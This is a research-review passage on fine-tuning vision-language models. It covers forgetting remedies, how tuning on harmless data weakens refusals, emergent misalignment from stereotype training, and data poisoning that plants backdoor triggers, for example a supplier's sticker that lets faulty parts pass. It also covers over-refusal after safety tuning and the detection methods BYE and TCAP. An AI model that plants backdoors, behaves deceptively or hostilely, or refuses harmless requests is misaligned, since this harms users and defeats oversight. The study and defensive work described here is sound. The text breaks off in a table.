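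| Averaging old and new weights | 70.3 | 75.9 | Not reported |

Training only the gate and up matrices gave the best average on the five skills, with almost no loss of held-out performance and no added overhead. It is a sensible first choice for a customer who controls the training. Zhu and colleagues also combined it with attention training, but this was no better overall.

Distillation here means keeping a frozen copy of the model from before the current task and penalising the new model for departing from its predictions. The training software adds a second term to the usual loss:

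penalty = Σ p_old log(p_old / p_new)

The sum runs over the tokens in the vocabulary, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the two models give each token. If the old model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is about 0.51. The penalty is zero if the predictions match. (The actual method also smooths the probabilities.) The method calculates the penalty on the new training examples, so it needs no old data, but it has to keep two models in memory and trains at little more than half the speed.

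Training few weights evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will forget little. LoRA lost slightly more on the held-out benchmarks than ordinary training of the same MLP matrices, and it reached only 33.7% on clocks, compared with 74.0% for ordinary training. The learning rate may partly explain this, because the paper lists only one for training the language model, and LoRA usually works best with a higher one.

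Averaging takes place after training. Each weight moves part of the way back to its old value:

W = 0.7 W_old + 0.3 W_new

A weight that rose from 0.50 to 0.60 would end up at 0.53. Zhu and colleagues tried five proportions and reported the one with the best balance, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. A customer would need to test several proportions for each task.

Yu and Ananiadou found that a similar method can also restore language ability. Moving Llama 3's weights part of the way back to their values before visual training raised its text average from 57.1% to 61.4%, about three-quarters of the way to the original 62.9%, and lowered its image average from 64.8% to 63.9%. Moving the weights all the way back restored the text average but reduced the image average to 48.6%. Yu and Ananiadou's own method also keeps the full change in the neurons that changed most during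 visual training, on the assumption that these store the new visual skills. This added complexity brought little benefit. It raised Llama 3's text average by another half a point without affecting the image average, and on Mistral it raised the text average by about a point but lowered the image average by 0.4 points.

Other methods choose which weights to protect before or during training. Huang and colleagues describe some that freeze the largest weights, on the assumption that these matter most for what the model already knows, and others that choose weights by the size of their gradients.

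Replay mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. Zhu and colleagues tried it and found that distillation worked better, but they give no figures. Replay can protect only the abilities that the added examples exercise.

### Options on a hosted service

Customers of a hosted service can't use most of these remedies. Microsoft's settings don't let them choose which layers to train, so they can't train only the attention projections or the gate and up matrices. Distillation requires changing the loss, and averaging requires access to the weights. The provider decides whether to use LoRA.

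Replay is possible because the customer controls the training file. A factory that tunes a model to count parts could add requests to describe the same photographs, questions about documents and some ordinary text. The answers would also be more varied, which should help if Zhu's explanation is right. The customer could do this without the developer's original data by having the base model answer the extra questions, then checking the answers and adding them to the file. This is somewhat like distillation, although the file contains only the words the base model produced, not its probabilities for the alternatives. Zhu and colleagues mention an earlier method for text models that also has the model generate its own practice examples. On OpenAI's service, the extra pictures couldn't include people.

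Shorter training may also help. Zhai's results suggest comparing the model after one pass with the model after three, and the versions Microsoft saves allow this within a single run. The comparison should cover the other tasks the customer cares about, because performance on them may fall while accuracy on the new task is still rising. It should also include requests the model ought to refuse, since ordinary benchmarks don't measure whether tuning has weakened refusals.

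The simplest protection against forgetting is to send only the specialised task to the tuned model and everything else to the base model, which tuning leaves unchanged. With an open-weight model and LoRA, one copy of the original weights can serve both. Routing requests this way doesn't help when a single request combines tasks, such as counting the parts in a photograph and then describing the damage, because the tuned model must still be able to do both.

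## Does tuning on harmless images weaken a model's safety training?

Training on harmless data often makes a model answer harmful requests more often. But most of the evidence comes from adding vision to a language model that has already had safety training, or from tuning a finished text model on harmless text. Few experiments seem to have tested a model's refusals after tuning a finished, safety-trained multimodal model on harmless images, as a customer would.

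### Adding vision to a language model

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) asked several language models and the multimodal models built from them the same text-only questions. For example, they compared Vicuna with LLaVA-1.5. One of their tests, XSTest, has 200 unsafe questions and 250 harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo. A program counted every response without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, so a useless reply to an unsafe question also counted as harmful.

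The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered. The last column is the second rate minus the first, a rough measure of how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of question.

| Model | Unsafe questions answered | Harmless questions answered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (text only) | 9.5 | 74.0 | 64.5 |
| LLaVA 7B | 26.5 | 91.2 | 64.7 |
| LLaVA 7B, LoRA | 31.0 | 88.0 | 57.0 |
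| LLaVA 7B, flagged data removed | 22.5 | 83.1 | 60.6 |
| LLaVA 7B, LoRA, flagged data removed | 21.5 | 88.0 | 66.5 |
| Vicuna 13B (text only) | 5.5 | 75.2 | 69.7 |
| LLaVA 13B | 10.0 | 85.2 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA 13B, LoRA | 14.5 | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| LLaVA 13B, flagged data removed | 6.5 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| LLaVA 13B, LoRA, flagged data removed | 10.5 | 84.8 | 74.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B (text only) | 3.0 | 68.4 | 65.4 |
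| MiniGPT-v2, built from Llama 2 with LoRA | 16.5 | 88.8 | 72.3 |

Visual training raised the harmful-answer rate in every case. The 7B model gave harmful answers to 19 of the 200 unsafe questions before training, 53 after it, and 62 after training with LoRA. On AdvBench, a set of direct harmful instructions, the increase was smaller, from 3.3% to 6.5%, or 10.6% with LoRA.

Part of the change is that the models became more willing to answer questions of any kind. LLaVA 7B answered about 17 percentage points more of both the unsafe and the harmless questions than Vicuna did. The gap between the two rates therefore barely changed, and it grew for the 13B models and MiniGPT-v2. Visual training seems to have reduced the models' general tendency to refuse more than their ability to recognise unsafe questions. Some users would welcome fewer refusals of harmless questions, but the additional harmful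 answers are still a safety problem.

Zong and colleagues suspected the training data. Language models had written much of it, and Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, flagged 247 of LLaVA's roughly 665,000 training examples, or about one in 2,700. These included sexual material, insults to religious groups, references to drug abuse and prompts designed to get around refusals. Retraining without them undid only part of the damage in the 7B model. In the fully tuned 13B model, it brought the number of harmful answers to unsafe questions to within two of Vicuna's. Llama Guard misses some harmful text, so the cleaned data may still have contained some.

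LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on all three safety tests and in both sizes of LLaVA, although it trains far fewer parameters. Zong and colleagues think that LoRA learns more readily from a small amount of data and so picked up more from the harmful examples. The 7B results fit this, because the gap between the methods nearly vanished once the flagged data was removed. The 13B results are less clear, because the LoRA model still answered eight more unsafe XSTest questions than the fully tuned model but slightly fewer AdvBench instructions. LoRA's usually higher learning rate may also have contributed. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) claims the opposite, that safety suffers more when training changes more parameters. A customer can't rely on LoRA to protect a model's refusals.

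In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) added vision to Llama 2 Chat 7B after removing every training example whose text was classified as unsafe by Llama Guard 3 or whose image was flagged by a detector. The model's average rate of harmful answers on text tests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. That average depends mostly on WildJailbreak, a test that includes disguised requests, where the rate rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. On SorryBench it rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. The new model gave harmful answers to 96.2% of harmful requests that involved images. It did about as well as before on ordinary language tasks.

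Lee and colleagues conclude that the adaptation itself erodes safety, even when the data is safe. Their experiment supports this but doesn't prove it. Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and graded the answers, so the kinds of harmful material it misses could have remained in the data.

They also found that the refusal rate for harmless questions fell from 68.0% to 19.6%. The starting figure is hard to reconcile with that of Zong and colleagues, who found that Llama 2 Chat answered 68.4% of the harmless questions in the same test. The two teams may have used different prompts, and the true size of the fall is uncertain.

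### Tuning a finished model

These early multimodal models had little or no safety training with images. Customers today usually start from a model that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests about images as well as text. Fine-tuning could weaken those refusals either more or less easily than it did Vicuna's.

The closest direct evidence comes from *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a remedy. The researchers transferred safe behaviour from a small text model to other models, including a vision-language model, and report that this made its safety more robust to later tuning. This suggests that ordinary safety training in such models is vulnerable, but the study tested one research method, not commercial services. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that harmless tuning also weakened refusals in models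 that take audio input, so the problem isn't confined to text.

The best measurements come from experiments that used only text. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) used LoRA to tune safety-trained models on harmless data, then gave them three sets of harmful requests. After tuning on school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to between 34% and 39% of the requests, depending on the set, and Gemma 2 2B to between 39% and 46%. Llama's rates were almost the same after tuning on medical questions or general instructions. Asif and Amiri don't give the untuned models' rates alongside these results, but Llama started at 7% in another of their experiments. If that figure is comparable, harmless tuning raised Llama's rate by about 30 percentage points.

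*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also found higher harmful-answer rates after tuning two older text models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on mathematics, sentiment classification and code. Even a small training file can have this effect. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the harmful-answer rate in earlier experiments on text models had sometimes already peaked after 100 harmless examples. Grab used that many examples to tune GPT-4o on street photographs, but nobody has published a before-and-after safety test of that model.

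Results for medical text models conflict. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared tuned medical models with the models they came from. Among versions of Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe answers were 59.6 percentage points more common in UltraMedical and 35.8 points less common in Aloe-Beta, whose developers had included medical safety examples in its training. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found UltraMedical models safer than their originals and Aloe models less safe. The second study tested instructions to a care robot instead of medical questions, which may partly explain the disagreement. Aloe-Beta's improvement is also less impressive because the comparison model gave unsafe answers 59.7% of the time, which left plenty of room to improve.

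A customer can't predict from these results how much safety a model would lose from tuning on a file of cheese photographs. The answers in such a file are a word or two long, while those in the mathematics data contain many steps of reasoning. The loss could be much smaller than 30 points, or larger for requests with a picture.

### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

An ordinary training file contains no refusals, so every example teaches the model to answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, cite earlier work which found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If so, a small change there can matter a lot. Suppose a model starts its response to a harmful request with a refusal 95% of the time, or odds of 19 to 1. If tuning lowers the score for that opening by 3, the odds fall by a factor of about 20 and the model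 refuses only 49% of the time.

This would also explain how a model can still recognise a harmful request after it stops refusing. The audio study found that tuning suppressed refusal but preserved the detection of harm. *Refusal Localizes* trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors of safe text models, and it could still separate harmful from harmless requests after a small amount of harmful tuning had almost eliminated refusals. Models without safety training separated the requests nearly as well, so this ability seems to come mostly from pre-training. Safety training adds the step from recognition to refusal, which *When Safety Routing Breaks* calls routing, and tuning appears to damage that step. Zong's results on XSTest fit this account, since the models still told the two kinds of question apart while refusing fewer of both.

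Asif and Amiri looked for the damage in the vectors themselves. They first found a few directions in the safe model's internal vectors that are associated with refusal. They then measured how much of the change that tuning makes to a vector lies along those directions:

interference = ‖P Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

Here Δ is the change in the vector, and P keeps only the part that lies along the refusal directions. For example, if a vector has two components and only the first lies along a refusal direction, a change of (3, 4) has an interference of 3/5, or 0.6. During one tuning run on Llama 3.1 8B, interference rose from 0.12 to 0.46 while the harmful-answer rate rose from 7% to 41%.

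Asif and Amiri argue that this damage is more specific than ordinary forgetting, while *Unforgotten Safety* treats it as forgetting and applies general remedies. Both accounts could be partly right. Interference and harmful answers rose together, which on its own is weak evidence that one causes the other. But when Asif and Amiri penalised movement along the refusal directions, harmful answers became much rarer.

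Some layers may matter more than others for preserving safety. Earlier work had linked layers 6 to 14 of Llama 2 Chat to recognising and refusing harmful requests. When Lee, Kim and colleagues froze these layers during visual training, this preserved some safety on text but only modestly improved safety on images. The researchers suggest that the original model's safety knowledge was mostly about text. Freezing layers 15 to 31 didn't prevent the loss of safety, even though visual training changed the vectors in those layers more.

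The content of the training file also matters, but customers can't easily check it for this risk. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes text experiments in which harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews evidence that the similarity between the tuning data and the original safety data also affects the damage. It notes that harmless examples are hard to screen because toxicity filters don't flag them.

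### Adding safety examples

Zong and colleagues also built VLGuard, a training set of 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless images. Each harmful image comes with a response that explains why the image is unsafe. Each harmless image comes with two requests, one acceptable and one harmful, so the model has to learn from the request as well as the picture. GPT-4 wrote the requests and responses.

A developer can mix these examples into the main visual training or use them in a later round. The table shows both for the fully tuned LLaVA 7B, in per cent:

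| Training | Unsafe XSTest questions answered | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests about harmless images answered | Harmful images not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 26.5 | 91.2 | 87.5 | 72.6 |
| VLGuard mixed in | 4.0 | 82.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Later round: VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples | 6.0 | 80.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Later round: VLGuard alone | 0.0 | 41.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

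The later round took less than an hour on two graphics processors. With the ordinary examples included, average performance on visual tasks rose from 61.4% to 62.8%. Without them, LLaVA refused most of the harmless questions that sounded dangerous. The 5,000 ordinary examples could be plain text, but the safety examples needed images. When Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with an existing set of text-only safety examples, LLaVA refused every direct harmful instruction in text but still answered 85% of the harmful requests about harmless images.

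Lee, Kim and colleagues tried VLGuard on their own model and found larger drawbacks. Mixing it into the training data reduced harmful answers about images from 96.2% to 3.1%, but on text the rate fell only from 54.4% to 44.8%. Training on VLGuard in a later round brought both rates down to 0.7%, but the model then refused 73.2% of harmless XSTest questions, and its average on three visual benchmarks fell from 64.3% to 42.3%. Almost all of that drop came from MME, where the score fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. The model lost only 3 to 5 points on the other two benchmarks, which suggests that on MME it was refusing or answering in the wrong format. These problems may have arisen because the later round used VLGuard without ordinary examples, as in the last row of the table.

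*Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025) helps to explain the excess refusals. Removing the harmless conversations from VLGuard made little difference to how well LLaVA models resisted harmful requests, so most of the resistance came from the refusals in the data. When refusals made up too much of the training data, the models began to refuse harmless requests as well. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) instead uses training answers that discuss what the pictures show and why the request is harmful before giving a safe response.

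Excess refusals also affect newer models. Rong and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 21% of harmless requests in the MOSSBench test before tuning on VLGuard and 95% after, according to *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026). *Visual Grounding Safety* reports a smaller increase on the same test with its own training data, from 15.3% to 24.7%.

The same paper shows that a model's safety can depend on the format of its answer. Before the extra training, the model tested refused 78.0% of one set of harmful requests when it had to answer in words, but only 9.7% when it had to point to something in the picture. Afterwards it refused more than 90% in both cases. A customer who tunes a model to output coordinates should test refusals in that format too.

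Another option is preference training, which Lee, Kim and colleagues applied to a multimodal version of Tulu 2, a text model with the same architecture as Llama 2. Training on text-only preferences lowered the rate of harmful answers about images only slightly, from 95.4% to 90.8%. Training on preferences that included images lowered it to 14.0%, but refusals of harmless questions rose from 14.4% to 42.0%.

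### Merging weights and constraining updates

Instead of training one model for both purposes, Lee, Kim and colleagues averaged two versions of the same multimodal model. One had gone through the VLGuard round, and the other had further training on conversations about images:

W = 0.4 W_safe + 0.6 W_conversation

The merged model gave about as few harmful answers as the safe version and kept most of the other version's visual ability. Like Zhu and colleagues, the researchers chose the proportion by comparing benchmark scores, which may make the result look slightly too good. Merging needs little computation, but it requires training both versions first.

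Asif and Amiri's method, RefusalGuard, protects refusals during the tuning itself. It freezes the model and trains small modules that edit its internal vectors, with a second term added to the usual loss:

L = L_task + λ ‖P Δ‖²

The second term penalises only the part of each edit that lies along the refusal directions. In the earlier example, a change of (3, 4) would incur a penalty of 9λ, all of it from the 3. The constant λ sets the balance between safety and the new task. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 cut the harmful-answer rate from 41% to 12% and lowered task performance from 78.1% to 77.2%. Raising it to 0.5 cut the harmful-answer rate to 7% but lowered performance to 74.9%.

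The next table compares the method with LoRA on harmless data. All the models are text-only. The figures are percentages, and the ranges cover the three sets of harmful requests.

| Model and tuning data | Harmful answers, LoRA | Harmful answers, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | 39–46 | 5–7 | 78.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 34–39 | 3.5–5 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
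| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 33–38 | 4–5.2 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | 34.5–39.5 | 4.8–5.5 | 82.7 | 80.4 |

A loss of about 2 points is worth accepting for such a large reduction in harmful answers, though a customer who tunes a model for a small gain in accuracy could lose much of that gain. The method also depends on finding the right refusal directions beforehand. In a multimodal model, directions found with text requests might not cover harmful requests that depend on a picture, just as freezing Llama 2's safety layers helped less with images than with text. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) criticises fixed penalties in general because they restrict harmless and damaging updates equally, and proposes adjusting the restriction during training.

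Developers could also make safety harder to remove. Shang and colleagues took a text model that had learned from safety-related data throughout pre-training and used it to train an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters. Later tuning on mathematics raised the second model's harmful-answer rate by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 points for the same model with ordinary safety training. The second model also averaged 48.2% on general tasks, compared with 27.4% for the first.

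On a hosted service, the customer's main option is to add safety examples to the training file, which is difficult with images. VLGuard includes hateful memes and photographs chosen for their private content, and OpenAI's filter would probably reject many of them because they show people. A customer could pair its own harmless pictures with requests the model should decline, but the provider might flag those requests too. To see whether the examples help, the customer would have to test the model before and after tuning, using harmful requests with and without pictures, and harmless requests that resemble them.

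## What happens when some of the training data is harmful or tampered with?

Harmless data can make a model refuse less often, and harmful data can also change how it answers ordinary questions. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on harmful examples from one narrow domain. Betley and colleagues described it in text models in a paper published in *Nature* in January 2026. According to *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026), models tuned only to write insecure code went on to express hostility to humans, give malicious life advice and act deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. They did this without a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals.

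### Training on stereotypes about faces

Gulati and Raval tested whether images can have a similar effect. They built a set of about 1,800 examples, each pairing a photograph of a face with a question that invites a stereotype. Larger models wrote the questions and answers. One question asks whether a teenage boy is already involved in street crime. The safe answer declines to judge him by his appearance, while the harmful one claims that a gang recruited him as a child and cites his necklace as evidence.

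The researchers fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on 1,500 examples. They added LoRA weights to both the vision and the language parts and went through the data once, which took 375 updates. They repeated the training at LoRA ranks from 8 to 256. Then they tested the models on 250 questions about everyday photographs and 150 text-only questions on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

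Another model, GLM-4.6V, scored each answer from 0 to 100. A score of 0 means the judge found nothing wrong, scores in the forties indicate partial help with something the model should have refused, and scores in the seventies indicate clearly harmful content. The tuned model answered every question three times, and the researchers averaged the worst score from each question. If three answers scored 10, 20 and 75, the question counted as 75, although their mean is 35.

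This rule measures a model's worst behavior rather than its usual behavior. It raises the scores. At rank 128, the result on image questions was 70.71 under the worst-of-three rule and 55.23 when the researchers averaged the three answers. The pattern across ranks was the same with both methods. The average score combines how often answers were harmful with how harmful they were, so a score of 70 doesn't mean that 70% of answers were harmful.

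The untuned model scored 1.37 on the image questions. After tuning at rank 8, it scored 39.12 with images and 1.19 on text alone. At rank 128, it scored 70.71 with images and 41.19 on text alone. Higher ranks produced higher scores, but the increase had nearly stopped by rank 256, where the model scored 71.38 with images.

### Why a text-only safety test could miss the damage

A customer who tested the rank-8 model only with text questions would see a score of 1.19 and could reasonably conclude that the tuning had done no harm. Rank 8 is closer than rank 128 to what a customer might typically use, so the text test misses the harm at a realistic setting.

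One possible explanation is that every training example contained a picture, so training linked the new behaviour to image tokens, which a text question doesn't have. At higher ranks, the behaviour also spread to text. Gulati and Raval suggest that the model combines information from images and text when it produces misaligned answers, but they did not test how this happens.

The gap may also come partly from the test itself. The two sets contained different questions, and the judge's instructions list misdescribing the picture as a possible sign of misalignment. Only answers to image questions can be penalised for that. In one published example, the tuned model described a skydiving scene that had nothing to do with the picture, and the judge gave the answer 95. Such an answer may reflect damaged image understanding more than harmful behaviour. The judge also had instructions to choose the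 higher score when in doubt.

A cleaner experiment would use the same questions with and without a picture, and score accuracy separately from harm. Even so, a customer would want to know about a jump as large as 1.37 to 39.12 on image questions, whatever its cause. A safety test for a visually tuned model should therefore include ordinary pictures unrelated to the training task.

### What if only a tenth of the data is harmful?

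Gulati and Raval also mixed harmful examples with benign ones, with harmful shares of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They used rank 128 and tested the models on the image questions. They report a score of 39.12 ± 1.51 with 10% harmful data and 70.71 with 100%, which is less than double. They conclude that even a small amount of contamination can do substantial damage.

However, the 10% result, 39.12 ± 1.51, is identical to the one reported for the rank-8 model trained entirely on harmful data. Two different models are very unlikely to match to two decimal places in both the average and the margin of error. The appendix doesn't explain the match, and one of the figures may be a copying mistake. An error in the 10% result would leave the damage from light contamination uncertain, while an error in the rank-8 result would leave the size of the gap between image and text tests at low rank uncertain.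 The two scores for the rank-128 model trained entirely on harmful data don't depend on either figure.

### Ten directions in the model's vectors

Gulati and Raval then looked for the misaligned behaviour in the model's internal vectors. They collected the vectors that the tuned model produced at the final token in connection with misaligned responses, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of their size and variation. Each direction has a singular value, σ, and the share captured by the k largest is

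ρ(k) = (σ_1² + … + σ_k²) / (sum of all σ²)

For example, if four directions have singular values of 3, 2, 1 and 1, the squares are 9, 4, 1 and 1. The first two directions account for 13/15, or 87%, of their sum.

Ten directions captured 60% to 70% of the total in the real model, and fewer than five captured most of it in the vision encoder. Gulati and Raval conclude that the harmful behaviour occupies a small part of the space of possible vectors, which might make it easier to detect or remove. But the formula uses the tuned model's vectors, not their difference from the base model's vectors, so some of the concentration may be ordinary structure that the base model shares.

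### Two partial remedies

The first remedy they tried, steering, leaves the weights alone and changes the internal vectors while the model writes its answer. The researchers gave the same prompts to the tuned and base models and averaged the difference between their vectors at one layer. They then subtracted a multiple of this average, c, from the tuned model's vector h:

h_new = h − αc

The constant α sets the steering strength. At layer 20, a strength of 1.7 lowered the score on image questions from 70.71 to 50.36, the best result from steering. At layer 25, the same strength lowered it only to 69.09, perhaps because such strong steering made the answers less coherent. Steering in the opposite direction at layer 20 raised the score to 79.17, which suggests that the direction is connected to the behaviour.

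Further fine-tuning worked better. Gulati and Raval trained the misaligned model on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated domain, since a customer might not know which data had caused the problem. The score fell by 42% to 40.79, still far above the base model's 1.37.

Experiments on language models give reason for caution about this recovery. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared after they controlled for response length. Gulati and Raval describe no such control, so some of the improvement they report could come from a change in answer style. Rao and colleagues also found that patterns in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to misalignment, did not consistently track the models' behaviour, which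 weakens the case for monitoring a model's internals instead of testing its answers.

A customer who can identify the harmful examples has the simpler option of deleting them and training again from the base model. Steering isn't available on a hosted service that gives no access to internal vectors.

### How far do the results generalise?

Gulati and Raval tested one small model and relied mainly on an automated judge. They report consistent patterns with other narrow datasets but give detailed results only for the faces. The training answers were openly racist, so a person or a text filter would probably notice them. OpenAI's service excludes faces, so it would not have accepted these pictures. A customer's real data is more likely to contain a few careless or prejudiced answers, whose effect could be much smaller.

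Several teams have reproduced emergent misalignment in text models. In *Emergent Misalignment and Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues found severe misalignment in smaller open models after training on dangerous medical advice. This was a short project for a training programme, and one commenter on their post was sceptical without more control experiments. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven across test questions, so a customer who asks only a few questions could miss it. They also tried changing the learning schedule, but found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data equally well and had better broad alignment.

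No one appears to have published a replication on another multimodal model. The experiment on faces is a good reason to test for emergent misalignment after vision fine-tuning, but it is not enough to estimate how often customers will encounter this misalignment.

### What is a backdoor?

Tennant and colleagues also found that training can make misalignment depend on a trigger. Such behaviour is called a backdoor. Someone plants it through the training data, and it appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. With images, the trigger might be a small patch or a faint pattern across the whole picture.

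A backdoor works like the printed mark on the chest X-rays, except that someone puts the mark there on purpose. Suppose a factory tunes a model to inspect parts, and a dishonest supplier provides some of the labelled photographs. If the supplier labels every faulty part that has a certain sticker "no defect", the model can lower its training loss by responding to the sticker. The factory's test photographs don't show the sticker, so the model passes the test. The supplier could then put the sticker on faulty parts to get them through inspection.

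The risk depends on who controls the pictures and who controls the answers. If drivers collect the photographs, as Grab's do, and company staff write the answers, a driver can tamper only with the pictures. A supplier of labelled photographs can tamper with both, and so can the owner of a website from which a company copies captioned pictures. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider of a tuning service has little or no control over the data its customers upload.

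Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a backdoor. In one experiment, researchers tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B on school science questions after tampering with 10% of the examples. The model still answered 91.72% of normal test questions correctly, but it gave the planted answer for 97.32% of pictures with the trigger. Papers call the second figure the attack success rate, a name they often also use for the harmful-answer rate.

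Crude countermeasures didn't help much. Randomly discarding a fifth of the training examples left the rate at 97.12%, because about a tenth of the remaining examples were tampered with. Cleaning each picture before it reaches the model lowered the rate to 66.48%, but also reduced accuracy on normal questions to 79.97%. Finding and removing the tampered examples, then training again, is more useful.

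### Detecting concentrated attention

Rong and colleagues' detection method, Believe Your Eyes (BYE), relies on the observation that a model with a backdoor may attend mostly to the trigger and ignore the rest of the picture. The method doesn't require a set of examples known to be clean.

The customer or provider first tunes the model on the whole suspect file, including any tampered examples, so that the model learns the backdoor if there is one. The software then runs the tuned model on every training example. At the moment the model begins its answer, the software records how much attention each layer gives to each image token. (A layer makes several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, and BYE averages them.)

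Next, the software measures how widely the attention is spread, using its entropy:

H = −Σ a_t log a_t

Here a_t is the share of attention that goes to image token t. With four image tokens that each receive 0.25, the entropy is 1.39. If one receives 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. Low entropy therefore indicates that the model is concentrating on a small part of the picture.

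Not every layer gives a useful signal. For each one, the software fits two bell curves to the entropies of all the examples and calculates how far apart they are:

separation = |μ_1 − μ_2| / √(σ_1² + σ_2²)

The μs are the centres of the curves, and the σs (not the singular values above) are their widths. If the centres are 5 and 3 and both widths are 0.5, the separation is 2.83. BYE keeps layers with a separation of at least 2. It averages each example's entropy over these layers, divides the examples into two groups again, and removes the group with lower entropy. The model then trains again on the remaining examples.

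The table shows the results, in per cent, for two open models, LLaVA-1.5 7B and InternVL2.5 8B. The trigger was a small patch, and 10% of each training file was tampered with.

| Model and task | Tampered examples found | Flagged examples that were tampered with | Planted answer before cleaning | Planted answer after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, science questions | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 0.05 |
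| LLaVA, diagrams | 86.4 | 99.9 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA, captions | 80.3 | 95.8 | 82.8 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA, satellite images | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| InternVL, science questions | 97.9 | 92.4 | 97.1 | 9.0 |
| InternVL, diagrams | 91.0 | 98.9 | 92.1 | 6.9 |
| InternVL, captions | 82.0 | 95.7 | 76.6 | 12.4 |
| InternVL, satellite images | 99.8 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 7.2 |

The science dataset had 6,218 examples, about 622 of which had been tampered with. For LLaVA, BYE found roughly 589 of these and wrongly removed about 7 clean examples. Accuracy on normal questions fell by only 2 points.

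Finding almost all the tampered examples didn't always remove the backdoor. On the satellite images, BYE missed about two of the 1,000 tampered examples in InternVL's training file, yet the retrained model still gave the planted answer to 7.2% of pictures with the trigger. LLaVA's backdoor nearly disappeared on the captions even though BYE missed almost a fifth of the tampered examples. A customer therefore can't judge from the detection rate alone whether the retrained model is safe.

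The method also depends on its threshold. When Rong and colleagues included every layer, fewer than half of the flagged examples had been tampered with. When they raised the threshold to 3, no layer qualified. They could choose a good value because they knew which examples they had changed, but a customer wouldn't know which examples were tampered with. Some legitimate tasks could also cause false alarms. A model that reads a distant road sign should concentrate its attention on a few image tokens, so low entropy may be normal for some of its pictures.

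### Comparing attention to instructions, images and questions

*TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) argues that attention entropy can reveal only triggers confined to a small area. If attention is spread evenly over n image tokens, its entropy is log n. A trigger covering 4 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens could reduce the entropy to 1.39, while one covering the whole picture could leave it as high as 6.36. BYE may therefore fail to detect a faint pattern across the picture.

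Tri-component attention profiling (TCAP), a method from Liu and colleagues, compares how much attention goes to three parts of the input: the fixed instructions and formatting markers, the image, and the user's question. It does not use where in the image the model attends. Liu and colleagues found that triggers disturb this balance in a few heads in the later layers. Some of these heads attend more to the image and less to the instructions, while others do the reverse.

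Like BYE, this method first tunes the model on the suspect file and runs it on every training example. For each head, it then adds up the attention that the instructions, the image and the question each receive when the answer begins. A head might give them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 on most examples, but 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 when the trigger is present.

The software then looks for heads with an unusual minority of examples. It uses the share of attention given to the instructions, because these are the same in every example and a tampered picture or question doesn't change their wording. For each head in the last eight layers, it fits between one and five bell curves to these shares and divides them into a small suspect group and a larger normal one. The score for the head is

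separation score = 1 / (overlap between the two groups + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An overlap of 0.2 gives a score of about 5, and an overlap of 0.01 gives about 100. TCAP keeps the ten heads with the highest scores.

Each of these ten heads votes on every example. The software estimates each head's reliability from its pattern of agreement with the others, because a simple majority would treat all ten as equally reliable. It then combines the votes into a probability that the example has been tampered with, removes the example if this exceeds 0.5, and keeps the rest for retraining.

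Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-VL 8B, using the science questions and five kinds of visual trigger. The figures are percentages:

| Trigger | Tampered examples found, BYE | Flagged examples tampered with, BYE | Tampered examples found, TCAP | Flagged examples tampered with, TCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.9 | 14.5 | 95.7 | 97.2 |
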